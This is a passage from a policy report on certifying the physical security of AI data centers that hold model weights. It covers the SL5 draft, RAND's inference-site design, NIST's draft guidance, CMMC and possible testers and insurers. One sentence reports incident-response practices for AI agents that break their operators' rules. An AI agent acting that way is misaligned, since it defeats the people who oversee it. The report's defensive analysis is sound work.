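Thiergart and colleagues call this self-certification, but in ANSI's terms it is a supplier's declaration. They list as an open question whether it provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

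One practical reason for the choice is that an AI developer with no classified work has no agency to sponsor it for SCIF accreditation, and even a sponsored contractor can wait more than a year. Another is that a chief security officer has good reason to protect the company's most valuable asset from theft.

That incentive is weaker than it looks. Nevo argues that AI companies would bear only a fraction of the harm if someone compromised their systems, and that one that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. A security officer who refused to approve a finished hall would leave billions of dollars of equipment idle and have to defend the decision to the people who paid for it.

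The draft also provides no substitutes for other important officials in the SCIF system. A private security officer would have to decide on TEMPEST protection without the classified threat list that government specialists use. Thiergart and colleagues don't say who could exempt a company from an SL5 construction rule, or whether customers would find out.

Government accreditation is possible for AI computing when the government is the customer. In *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, Constantin (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos will run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers for intelligence and defense agencies. An outside official has approved those facilities for classified information, an assurance that an SL5 declaration would not provide. However, SCIF accreditation does not cover SL5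 measures such as the cap on outgoing data.

### What outsiders would check

In an SL5 facility, only the encryption devices on links between sites clearly need an outside certificate. They must contain cryptographic modules validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3. Thiergart and colleagues consider NSA-certified encryptors stronger, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

The company carries out or arranges most of the other checks. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, it tests a sample to confirm that their memory isolation works and that they reject unsigned code. It must also test, at intervals it chooses, whether data can escape from the protected network. Independent reviews of suppliers are optional under NIST's catalog. The draft does not require an independent inspection of the finished building or a mock attack on it.

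Later versions may be stricter, since most of the controls are still to come. Until then, two companies could declare that they meet version 0.1 after very different amounts of testing.

### Power, cooling and other open questions

An inspector would also need to know how Red Zones are classified for TEMPEST purposes, which the Task Force has not yet decided. Such classifications usually set the shielding required for a room and its equipment according to how much the room's signals fade before they reach a place where an outsider could intercept them. Without a classification, a hall in the middle of a large fenced site might have to meet the same requirements as one beside a public road.

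Thiergart and colleagues are considering a requirement below the full 100 decibels for racks. They also haven't decided whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A company that builds now has to guess what the standard will require, and these choices would greatly affect the cost.

Another open question is how far Red Zones must be isolated from one another when they share power, cooling or fire suppression. A shared cooling plant could let a saboteur stop two halls without entering either. Metal pipes and power lines can also carry signals out of a room. Giving every Red Zone its own plant would solve both problems but would be expensive at the scale of current AI sites. Help Net Security cites an estimate of 751 megawatts for Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana.

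The draft's list of attacks includes intruders but not missiles or drones. Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security. The attacks caused regional outages. A Red Zone's shell would do little against such an attack, and it is hard to see how any private certificate could cover one.

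### RAND's design for running finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) instead proposes new buildings designed only to run trained models ("inference") at SL5. The design includes only the features needed for inference, which leaves fewer parts to protect and makes it practical to examine each one closely.

Data moves between parts of the site through data diodes, which are links that physically carry information in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of a fiber and a sensor at the other, with nothing at the sensor end that could send light back. An attacker who sends commands in through a diode gets no reply along it. But answers to users have to leave the site, and a diode on the outgoing path would also carry pieces of the weights, so the site needs strict control over what passes through that link.

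RAND relies on formal verification for the most critical parts, including the rules for passing data between areas. Engineers write down exactly what a part must do and then prove mathematically that the design does it. This can rule out whole classes of error that testing might miss. The proof covers only the design, so someone must still check that the delivered hardware matches it and that no one has altered the hardware since. Restricting physical access helps prevent such alterations.

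In the March 2026 presentation *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) show how engineers might arrive at a design like this. They started from the losses an AI data center must avoid, listed the steps needed to do its work, and cut every step and feature they could. They chose fixed software, custom equipment, no networking, few physical deliveries and very few people on site. Users would have to tolerate delays and interruptions.

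Comer, who works at RAND, and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside". If they are right, this is a serious objection to the Task Force's overlay, which adds controls to a catalog written for all kinds of systems. However, they drew this conclusion from a design exercise and did not compare finished sites. The Task Force also has a harder job because it wants researchers to keep working inside the protected network.

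RAND acknowledges that its design is unsuitable for general use because of its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access. It recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They are a poor fit for training, because researchers keep changing the code, large amounts of data have to be brought in, and technicians have to replace failed machines. A developer would still need to protect its training cluster, because a thief could copy the weights there before they reached the secure site.

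A simple site with fixed software should be easier to certify than a research cluster. An assessor could compare the site with its approved design each year and treat any difference as a fault. At a cluster where the code changes daily, much of the assessment would soon be out of date.

### Prototypes and costs

RAND believes that companies or governments could build its design today with proven technology, and recommends starting on detailed design and prototypes. *Guy*, a profile by the research program MATS of the engineer leading the Task Force's data center project, describes mock SL5 data centers that the team is prototyping with leading AI companies. The profile does not name a site or a budget. A mock facility could show whether technicians can work under the two-person rule, or whether a shielded rack overheats, well before construction begins.

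Nevo proposes that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy first build small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. These sites could test individual parts of SL5 while doing sensitive government work, and could protect a model in an emergency if its importance became clear only after training. Full-scale sites would follow. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it runs the national laboratories. Nevo considers a highly secure AI data center unlikely without government support.

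He puts the cost of the full-scale sites in the tens of billions of dollars, but large AI data centers already cost that much without SL5 security. The Stargate site planned in the United Arab Emirates, for example, is a $30 billion project. A developer deciding whether to build for SL5 needs to know how much the shielding, guards and lost working time would add, and neither Nevo nor the Task Force has published an estimate.

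## Certificates data centers hold today and the NIST draft for AI sites

The SL5 draft would let each company approve its own building, but many data centers already hold certificates or reports from outside auditors. Customers ask for these partly to save work. *Data Center Dangers*, a guide by the accounting and consulting firm BDO, warns that a data center without them may face hundreds of client security questionnaires a year.

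AI companies ask their suppliers for similar evidence. Coalfire's *AI Governance*, a blog post by a company that sells assessments, lists what suppliers may have to meet under contract, including ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, NIST's control baselines, and standards for quality management and card payments. The list has no grade for resistance to a break-in. The usual data center certificates cover locks, cameras and visitors to varying degrees, but a site can earn any of them without anyone attacking the building:

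| Certificate or report | What it covers | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organization manages information security | Reads documents, interviews staff and visits sites |
| SOC 2 | Whether a company's controls are suitable and, in some reports, whether they worked | Checks records and samples, and may visit |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services that US agencies use | Checks controls and attacks the service through its software and networks |
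| Uptime Institute Tiers I to IV | Continuity of power and cooling | Reads the design, or watches fault tests at the finished site |
| TIA-942 Ratings 1 to 4 | Telecommunications, building, power and cooling | Reads the design, or inspects the finished site |
| EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237 | Availability, and protection of each area | Reads the plans and inspects the site |

### Audits of how a company manages security

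ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its own risks, chooses its protections and decides which parts of the business the certificate will cover. The standard's reference list of 93 controls includes 14 physical ones, such as secure perimeters, entry controls and monitoring. An outside certifier reads the company's documents and visits to see whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier returns each year during that time.

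The certifier can confirm that a data hall has a locked door and a badge reader, but doesn't assess how long the door would withstand a drill, because the standard sets no resistance time.

SOC 2 is a report rather than a certificate. An accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, including one on physical access to buildings and equipment. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For physical access, the auditor might check whether former employees' badges still open the doors, or whether the visitor log names an escort for each guest.

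Auditors usually check a sample of records, which can easily miss a rare lapse. Suppose guards fail to escort the visitor on 2 percent of visits, and the auditor examines 25 random visits. The chance that guards escorted all 25 visitors is 0.98²⁵, or about 60 percent. A spy posing as a repair technician needs only one unescorted visit, and the log may not record the lapse.

The scope of a report also matters for model weights. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company can leave that company's buildings out of its own SOC 2 report and refer customers to the cloud company's report. Customers might then read a report that finds no problems at the developer but does not cover the data hall where the weights are stored. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tells auditors to obtain any SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 reports and confirm that they cover the training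 environment. This is sensible advice, but an auditor who follows it is relying on another auditor's account of the building.

FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, is more demanding because its assessors also carry out penetration tests, attacking the service through its networks and software. They check physical protections against NIST's catalog of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. The catalog includes an optional control that calls for attempts, announced or unannounced, to get past a building's entrances. NIST does not select this control for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so an agency or company has to add it.

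### Tiers that grade uptime

The Uptime Institute, a private company, issues the best-known data center grades, four tiers that rate how well a site's power and cooling keep running. Tier I has basic capacity, and Tier II adds spare components. At Tier III, staff can take any part of the power or cooling system out of service for maintenance without stopping the computers. A Tier IV site keeps running after an unexpected failure in one of those systems.

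Uptime Institute certifies data center designs from documents and certifies finished sites separately. For a finished site, its engineers visit and watch staff switch off equipment to see whether the remaining equipment takes over. Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor SOC 2 requires a performance test of a whole building like this one, though the test simulates accidents rather than attacks.

That difference matters a lot for sabotage. Suppose a hall has two independent cooling systems, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month. The chance of both failing in the same month is 0.01 percent, which most customers would accept. But an intruder who can reach both systems can stop them both. A Tier IV site should survive a saboteur who damages one pump, but it may be no harder to enter than a Tier I site.

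TIA-942, from the US Telecommunications Industry Association, also has four ratings, which follow much the same steps from basic capacity to fault tolerance. It covers the building as well as the power, cooling and cabling, and higher ratings require more access control and camera coverage. A site's overall rating is the lowest it receives in any of these areas. A highly rated site should therefore have reasonable physical security, but the rating does not specify how long it would take an intruder to get through a wall.

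Newman, in *Standards as the Foundation for Responsible AI Data Center Development*, argues that legislation rarely defines how engineers should build and run data centers, and that officials could refer to industry standards in permits, procurement and certification. If a state required a high TIA-942 rating for every AI site, it would probably get reliable buildings, but it could not assume that they would keep out a team trying to copy model weights.

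### European protection classes

The European data center standards, EN 50600, and the international series based on them, ISO/IEC 22237, grade availability and protection separately. A reader can therefore distinguish how well a site resists outages from how secure it is.

The four protection classes apply to areas within a site. For control of access, they work roughly as follows:

| Class | Who may enter |
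|---|---|
| 1 | The public, or anyone with ordinary business there |
| 2 | All authorized staff and visitors |
| 3 | Specified staff and visitors; others need an escort |
| 4 | Specified staff with an identified need; others need an escort |

A reception area might be Class 1 and a server hall Class 3 or 4, with each more restricted area inside a less restricted one, much like the nested zones in the SL5 draft. The standards also cover intrusion, fire and other hazards in each area. This classification is closer to a physical security grade than any other common data center scheme.

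Certifiers read the plans and inspect the site, but they don't try to break through the boundaries. An operator could improve the evidence by installing doors and partitions that have a tested grade, such as an LPS 1175 rating, where one class meets the next. The certificate would describe who may cross each boundary, and the product grades would show how long an intruder would need to break through. The operator would still have to show that the installer had left no weaker route around the door.

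### What the existing standards miss at AI sites

In a February 2026 analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the NIST catalog, with the needs of a data center where a single owner trains leading AI models. It concluded that the most common standards were not designed for AI training, though many of their controls still apply. Whether operators treat an AI site like any other data center or improvise their own protections, they lack a consistent way to show outsiders how well the site is protected.

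The foundation considers physical attacks more important when the likely attacker is a state. Ordinary standards rarely require enough protection against leaking signals, so a site could pass its usual audits and still be vulnerable to an eavesdropper in the building next door. The foundation suggests starting with the controls NIST selects for high-impact systems and adding others for AI, but its near-term recommendations include no specific measures for walls, guards or shielding.

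That starting point includes visitor records, intrusion alarms and control of entrances. It leaves out protection against signal leakage and the optional tests in which people try to get past a building's entrances. An AI standard built on it would have to add both, but the SL5 draft adds only the protection against signal leakage.

The foundation found that current standards don't adequately address who can read or change checkpoints. An auditor used to ordinary companies may see checkpoint storage as just another backup system. The foundation recommends treating every system that stores checkpoints as highly privileged. It is concerned about tampering as well as theft, since a developer might unknowingly resume training from a checkpoint that a saboteur had altered.

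Another gap is in the network that administrators use to control servers remotely. Each server has a small management processor that can restart it or change its basic settings, and an attacker who takes over the network connecting these processors can affect much of a cluster. A cabinet that holds this network's equipment may therefore need as much protection as the data hall, although a floor plan might label it a utility closet.

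The foundation compared the standards with the needs of AI training and did not grade particular sites. Some operators may guard their buildings far better than their certificates require, but a customer who sees only the certificates cannot tell which.

### ETSI's specification for AI platforms

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, has since published TS 104 033, which sets security requirements for the computers, storage, networks and software that run AI models in data centers and smaller local sites. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), the requirements fall into six groups: identity and access, data protection, integrity, auditing, incident response, and resilience.

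None of the six, as reported, is about physical security. "Access" here means access to the computing platform, not to the room. The specification does address some consequences of physical access. For example, it calls for stored models to be encrypted and for decryption to work only on particular hardware, so a thief who took a drive could not read it without also getting that hardware.

ETSI prohibits remote access to root accounts, which have complete control of a machine. An administrator who needs such an account presumably has to connect locally, so whoever controls entry to the room also partly controls root access. A site could meet the reported requirements and still have poor control over who enters that room.

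### From the AI Action Plan to a NIST draft

The US government has been working toward standards that might eventually cover the building too. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers". ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that the plan gave the lead to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, working with industry. The recommendation does not mention certification or testing.

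The White House's AI Action Plan also called for high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. These must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", according to the plan as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. RAND defined SL5 for essentially the same attacker.

According to an opinion article in The Hill, a law passed with the 2024 defense budget required the General Services Administration to set minimum requirements for new federal data centers, including protection against physical intrusion. Those requirements are a precedent for including physical security in federal rules, but they do not set a resistance grade for private AI sites.

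On July 27, 2026, NIST published Special Publication 800-239, its first draft in response to the Action Plan. Guo, of NIST's Computer Security Division, and Tomlinson, of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), wrote the draft. IAPS also recommends that these two offices work together on an AI data center standard. The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, then lists threats and possible defenses. It is a basis for later guidelines and contains no security levels, test methods or pass marks.

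The NIST draft divides an AI data center into four zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. The zones group equipment by function, so there may be no walls between them. The Red Zones in the SL5 draft, by contrast, are physical areas with their own construction rules.

Some of the suggested defenses would still help against someone who got inside. Guo and Tomlinson mention limiting how fast data can enter and leave high-security sites, and sometimes physically separating systems from outside networks. They also discuss training one model across several data centers joined by dedicated fiber, as Microsoft does. An attacker could intercept traffic between the buildings, and a certificate for either building would probably not cover the fiber link.

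Guo and Tomlinson's most useful idea for certification may be what they call verification by design. They propose building monitoring and compliance checks into the data center from the start, so that operators can show results continuously. Ordinary audits record the state of a site at one moment, while software, models and data change constantly. For physical security, continuous checks could work well for door alarms, entry records and guard patrols. They would not show how strong a wall is, because a sensor can detect only whether someone has attacked the wall.

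Companies do not have to follow the draft, but the law firm Wiley Rein expects it to influence federal contracts, noting in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST's 800-53 catalog became mandatory for many contractors. NIST's guidance may have less force at the most sensitive government sites, because by law it applies to national security systems only if the officials responsible for them approve. Many of the military and intelligence data centers in the Action Plan would probably be such systems.

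### The initiative that should cover the building

Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, its surroundings, the supply chain and personnel to a "correlative initiative". They don't name it or say when it will publish anything. They say that a security framework for the entire data center is in progress and that a separate effort to protect power and cooling controls is already under way.

The best clue comes from an online workshop that NIST ran with the Defense Department's supercomputing program on July 22 and 23, 2026, just before the draft came out. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* describes the workshop as part of the agency's effort to develop secure AI data center standards. The agenda (NIST, 2026) lists a talk by Tomlinson called "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework", separate from Guo's talk on the computing environment. Tomlinson also chaired a session on control systems,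 construction and physical security.

The framework in Tomlinson's talk could therefore plausibly be the missing initiative, though neither the agenda nor the draft confirms it. If it is, CAISI will probably play a large part in writing rules for the building. The Defense Department may too, since two people from its supercomputing program led the workshop's discussion of facilities.

In the construction session, Luis Cosio of the SL5 project presented "AI705", which adapts the government's SCIF rules to AI data centers and has strict construction requirements. On the first day, RAND presented its SL3 standard, which is meant mainly to protect against criminals and insiders. NIST has not said whether it will adopt either of these detailed proposals, or whether a federal standard would have levels.

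A site that followed only the draft on the computing environment would have an important gap in power and cooling. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to developers, describes an October 2026 attack on refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets. The attackers raised the temperature, and the affected stores had to throw away stock. Someone who did the same to a data center's cooling system could stop a training run without touching a server.

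Other NIST projects overlap with the initiative but do not replace it. NIST is developing cybersecurity guidance for building systems and revising its guide to industrial control systems, with a new draft of the guide due later in 2026. These could help protect the computers that run chillers, door locks and alarms, but they do not cover wall thickness or guard response times.

### Since the comment period closed

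Comments on the draft closed on September 25, 2026. As of early December, NIST does not appear to have published a final version or a companion draft on the building. Just over two months is a short time for a document of this kind, so the lack of a new document isn't evidence that NIST has abandoned the work.

An executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Work on the building standard may therefore now appear under another name, and searching for both terms would help readers find it.

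The center has been working on other parts of the Action Plan. In October it joined the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The NSA has also published advice on protecting industrial control systems in defense settings. That advice could be useful at a military AI site, but the NSA did not write it specifically for data centers.

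Data center developers also face a growing set of federal security requirements. WilmerHale lists reviews of foreign investment and of property near military sites, limits on foreign access to sensitive data, and export controls on advanced chips. These rules can keep a hostile state from buying into a data center or renting its chips, but they do not measure how well the building would resist a break-in by that state's agents.

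### What developers disclose

Public statements by the leading AI developers are much less specific than any of these standards. Anthropic, for example, has admitted that its security falls short against advanced state hackers, but an outsider can't learn from that admission how many buildings hold the weights, how long their walls would delay an intruder or how soon guards would arrive.

The SL3 assessments reported by the Financial Times suggest that someone has examined Anthropic's and OpenAI's security in some detail. Press accounts do not establish whether the assessors visited the data centers or tried to get past the guards.

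Outsiders may have done checks that the public cannot see. Companies normally share SOC 2 reports only with customers and others who agree to keep them confidential. A developer also has good reason not to publish how a test team got into its building, at least until it has closed that route.

A developer could keep its methods and site layouts secret and still publish who tested its sites, what kind of attacker the testers imitated, how long they had and whether the developer has fixed the weaknesses they found. RAND notes that some AI companies have made voluntary security commitments, but that competition and inconsistent practices raise doubts about relying on self-regulation. Disclosures in a common form would at least let customers compare those commitments.

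A developer that rents its data center would need the owner's cooperation to test the building's physical security. The owner controls the guards and the walls, may have other tenants, and might refuse to let one tenant's testers attack a shared building. The developer could negotiate a right to test before signing the lease, when it has the most influence over the terms.

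## Who would test and certify AI facilities

If a developer chooses the people who test its data center, pays them and keeps the results, customers learn little from hearing that the site passed. In a 2025 report for RAND, Mitch and colleagues looked for better arrangements by comparing American programs that enforce security at nuclear and chemical plants, electric utilities, health care companies, card payment firms and government contractors. They also held 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and the security industry.

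### Four ways to organize testing

Mitch and colleagues describe four approaches. They rate how much security each would achieve, how likely developers would be to comply, and how heavily it would burden the industry:

| Approach | Who inspects | What follows a failure | Security | Compliance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government regulator | The regulator's staff and government attack teams | Repair deadline, then fines, suspension of work and public naming | High | High | High |
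| Authorization for federal use | Accredited private assessors; a federal office decides | Repair plan, then loss of authorization | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Private auditors; an industry committee decides | Repair plan, then loss of the certificate and public naming | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | The company, or testers it invites | No set penalty | Low | Low | Low |

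The ratings are judgments by Mitch and colleagues, who found too little public data on the existing programs to say which protects best. Few of the people they interviewed worked at AI developers. Their ratings of the burden of industry certification are also inconsistent: low in their summary and moderate in a later comparison.

Under the strictest approach, Congress would turn the Commerce Department's AI standards center into a regulator. A developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to write a plan for defending against foreign states and undergo regular audits and government-run test attacks. Inspectors would visit the sites, check who can get in, and check whether staff follow the plan. The federal and industry programs call for periodic audits by private assessors but do not specify site visits.

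A developer that failed a test might have 30 days to repair a critical weakness. If it missed that deadline, fines could start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, capped at perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would reach its $1 billion cap after 198 days. The regulator could also halt the training of new models, which would probably worry a leading developer more than the fine.

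Authorization for federal use would extend FedRAMP from cloud services to AI developers, and would not need a new law. The developer would pick an accredited assessor, and a federal office would grant an authorization lasting perhaps two years. Mitch and colleagues would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle secret data, while the regulator they propose would generally aim for SL3 and SL4. This seems to conflict with their view that a regulator would set the strictest standard, though a regulator would at least cover every high-risk developer.

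Federal approval also does not always cover the facility where a model is trained. Agencies already use some leading models through approved cloud services, and developers can offer them this way without applying all of the government's controls to their own development systems.

An industry consortium would accredit its own auditors, settle disputes and list certified models in a public registry. Developers could decline to join, but members would have to accept its findings. Mitch and colleagues found no existing body large enough, though two industry groups, the Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI, might grow into the role. The electricity industry's experience is discouraging. Its reliability council relied on voluntary rules for years, but some companies did not fully follow them, and the council eventually asked Congress for the power to penalize violators.

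Under self-regulation, nobody outside the company would have a right to enter. The government would share intelligence, help write standards, and offer to vet staff and test defenses.

Taxpayers would pay for the regulator's inspectors and for government attack teams, which already work free of charge for defense contractors. Private assessors would presumably bill the developer, as they do in the defense industry.

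### What happened when the Pentagon relied on private assessors

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to replace contractors' own assurances with outside checks. According to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the think tank CSIS, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information have had to follow NIST's security standards since 2017, but for eight years the government mostly took their word that they did. In 2022 the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation. That record gives reason to doubt the self-accreditation in the SL5 draft, although a leading AI developer has more at stake and far more security staff than most contractors.

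The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) has three levels. At Level 1, companies assess themselves against 15 requirements. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and private assessors must check companies with defense-related information every three years, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Level 3 adds 24 requirements to protect against advanced attackers, and the department's own assessors check compliance.

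By late 2025 the program had 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors, while about 200,000 companies supplied the department. If one in ten of those companies needed an outside assessment every three years, each organization would have to complete about 72 assessments a year. GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials could waive the requirement, but frequent waivers would defeat the program's purpose.

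On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the outside assessments, four months before most of them were due to become compulsory. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that small suppliers had complained of long waits and of costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Thomas Graham of Redspin, which carries out the assessments, told ExecutiveGov that waits were not long.

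The assessor's fee was a small part of the cost. The department estimated that a first Level 2 assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, including roughly $31,000 for the assessment organization. The Small Business Administration put the total, including fixing weak systems, at up to $594,000. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that one company with five employees was quoted just under $200,000.

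The pause was still in force in mid-November. By then a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The department had received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause, and its chief information officer wanted a program that relied less on point-in-time assessments (SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026)).

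Most of these problems would not carry over to AI. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a few dozen good assessors might be enough, and these companies could all easily afford $102,000. The quality of the assessors is a more serious problem. An assessment organization must meet 12 requirements before it can start work, according to an audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025). The auditors concluded that the department had not effectively carried out the procedures for checking them, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*. If an AI program had unsuitable assessors, a foreign intelligence service could use them to gain access to the sites it most wants to enter.

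Government programs are also short of staff. Mitch and colleagues report that FedRAMP delays led some agencies to use cloud services without authorization. The health department's staff for investigating medical privacy breaches fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose substantially.

### Who could do the testing

A tester of AI sites would need to know how states steal secrets, and to be independent of the developer. Some of the threats are classified, so the tester may need a security clearance. The tester also needs the power to enter the site, and someone must be able to refuse the certificate. The likely candidates compare roughly as follows:

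| Candidate | Skill at state methods | Independence | Access to secrets | Power to enter and refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial certifiers | Good with tools and barriers, less with espionage | The client pays | Usually none | By contract; can refuse their own certificate |
| Accredited assessors | Mainly check requirements | The client chooses and pays | Varies | By contract; sometimes the government decides |
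| Intelligence and defense agencies | Strongest | No fee, but may be customers | Yes | Need consent or a law |
| Red-team firms | Can be strong | The client usually pays | Varies | By contract; seldom certify |
| Insurers | Would hire others | Their own money is at risk | Usually none | Can refuse cover |

**Commercial certifiers** already test doors and walls by attacking them, audit factories, and withdraw certificates. They have a reason to be lenient because their clients pay them, but a certifier with thousands of clients would risk its reputation for little gain by favoring one. Separating the laboratory from the certifier, as the European Certification Body does, also reduces this conflict of interest. These companies would need to hire staff with security clearances to look for listening devices or judge shielding.

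**Accredited assessors** are better suited to checking that a company has done what a standard requires. A CMMC assessor reads policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests selected measures. This method would also work for much of SL3, such as the two locked entrances and the patrol records. It's less convincing against a state, whose agents would look for whatever the standard had left out. Even routine checks have been unreliable in the card payment industry, where researchers found that some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

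Government teams know the most about state attackers. Some red teams use classified intelligence to imitate Chinese and Russian methods, and they can work for much longer than private testers. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, once spent eight months attacking a civilian agency's defenses, while Mitch and colleagues found that private engagements typically last two or three months. Since at least 2022, military red teams have also worked with national laboratories on tests designed for AI.

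These teams are scarce. The military's teams have chronic trouble keeping staff, and CISA's teams lost people in early 2025. They also mainly attack networks, so testing the building would require other specialists, perhaps like the commandos who advise on mock assaults at nuclear plants. Developers may not want them, for fear of exposing trade secrets or inviting more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with an open exercise in which the attackers and the company's defenders work side by side. That would build trust and train the defenders, but it would be poor evidence for a certificate because the defenders would know every move.

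**Specialist red-team firms** can imitate a spy more freely than an assessor following a checklist. Mitch and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to hire outside teams for some tests of their networks. The field is small, which makes independence difficult. For example, the chief executive of the security company Irregular co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on the five security levels, and Irregular and Anthropic jointly wrote a design paper on protecting weights. Testers need this expertise, but a firm should not grade a site it helped to design. A certification scheme could bar firms from testing any site they had recently advised on.

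Private testers could get some of the access that government teams have. Mitch and colleagues propose that the government vet AI developers' staff in sensitive jobs, and the same arrangement could cover the developers' testers. Requiring a full clearance would exclude non-US citizens. A narrower check, such as one for links to foreign intelligence services, could include foreign nationals but would need new legal authority. The agency that investigates applicants for clearances already has a large backlog.

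No single candidate does well on every point, so dividing the work seems more promising. CMMC is a useful model because it uses private assessors at Level 2 and government assessors at Level 3. For AI sites, accredited assessors could check SL3, and a cleared government team could test SL4 and SL5. A separate body could then decide whether to certify the site, as NIST does for cryptographic modules after a private laboratory has tested them. Congress or the developers would still have to give the government team a right of entry.

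### What insurers might pay for

Insurers could encourage the testing of AI data centers, as they once did for safes. Chips and cooling plants are expensive and fairly easy to value. A property insurer could charge less for a site with tested barriers and guards who arrive quickly, because it would expect to pay for less damage by intruders. It would also want an honest test, since it would have to cover the damage if the test was wrong.

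Stolen weights are much harder to insure because insurers have few known cases from which to calculate a premium. Most of the harm would also fall on the public, and an insurer has no reason to prevent losses it doesn't cover. A discount on property insurance would therefore encourage protection against sabotage more than against espionage. A policy might also exclude attacks by states.

This could change if the law required developers to compensate people harmed by a stolen model. Liability insurers would then have a strong reason to ask how well developers guarded the weights at each site.

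### What a certifier could publish

A full test report would be useful to burglars because it would describe which door gave way first, which areas the cameras missed and how long the guards took to respond. It could stay useful for months, since some of these weaknesses take that long to repair. A developer may also use the same design at several sites, so a report on one building could help someone break into another.

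Mitch and colleagues suggest several ways to inform the public with less risk. The industry body they propose would publish only whether each model was certified and summaries of any violations the developer refused to fix. Their proposed regulator would issue a yearly report on common weaknesses without naming the companies. In October 2023, the NSA and CISA published a similar list of ten common security mistakes their teams had found at many large organizations.

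Anonymity is harder to preserve in the AI industry. If a report covered only five developers and mentioned an unguarded loading dock at a desert site, many readers could guess whose it was. The regulator might have to delay publishing such details until every developer had checked for the same fault.

Naming a developer that fails carries a similar risk, because attackers learn where to look. The threat of publicity still puts useful pressure on a company. As a compromise, the certifier could suspend the certificate at once, which warns customers, and explain the reason only after the repair.

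The certificate could safely state the basic facts about the test, which site and threats it covers, and when it expires. The developer could let its regulator, its insurer and a few large customers read the full report in a guarded room without taking copies, but other readers of the certificate would have to trust the certifier.

### Laws that could require physical security

The most direct route to a physical security requirement is the US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. According to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI. The standards must address risks including insider threats and poisoned training data. The department must then write the framework into its procurement rules and CMMC, according to *CMMC for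 AI?* (2026), a client advisory from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The framework would bind contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon.

The framework could therefore apply to a building where a contractor keeps model weights. Its requirements for that building may be modest, because the Pentagon must weigh the cost of each one against its benefit, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A developer that sold nothing to the Pentagon could ignore the framework.

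Enforcement is also uncertain, because Section 1513 relies on a program whose outside assessments are suspended. Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* reports that the department will not require new private assessments, or new government assessments at Level 3, during the pause. If the AI framework arrived before the pause ended, contractors might assess themselves. They would have some reason to be truthful, because the government can sue contractors that make false claims about their security.

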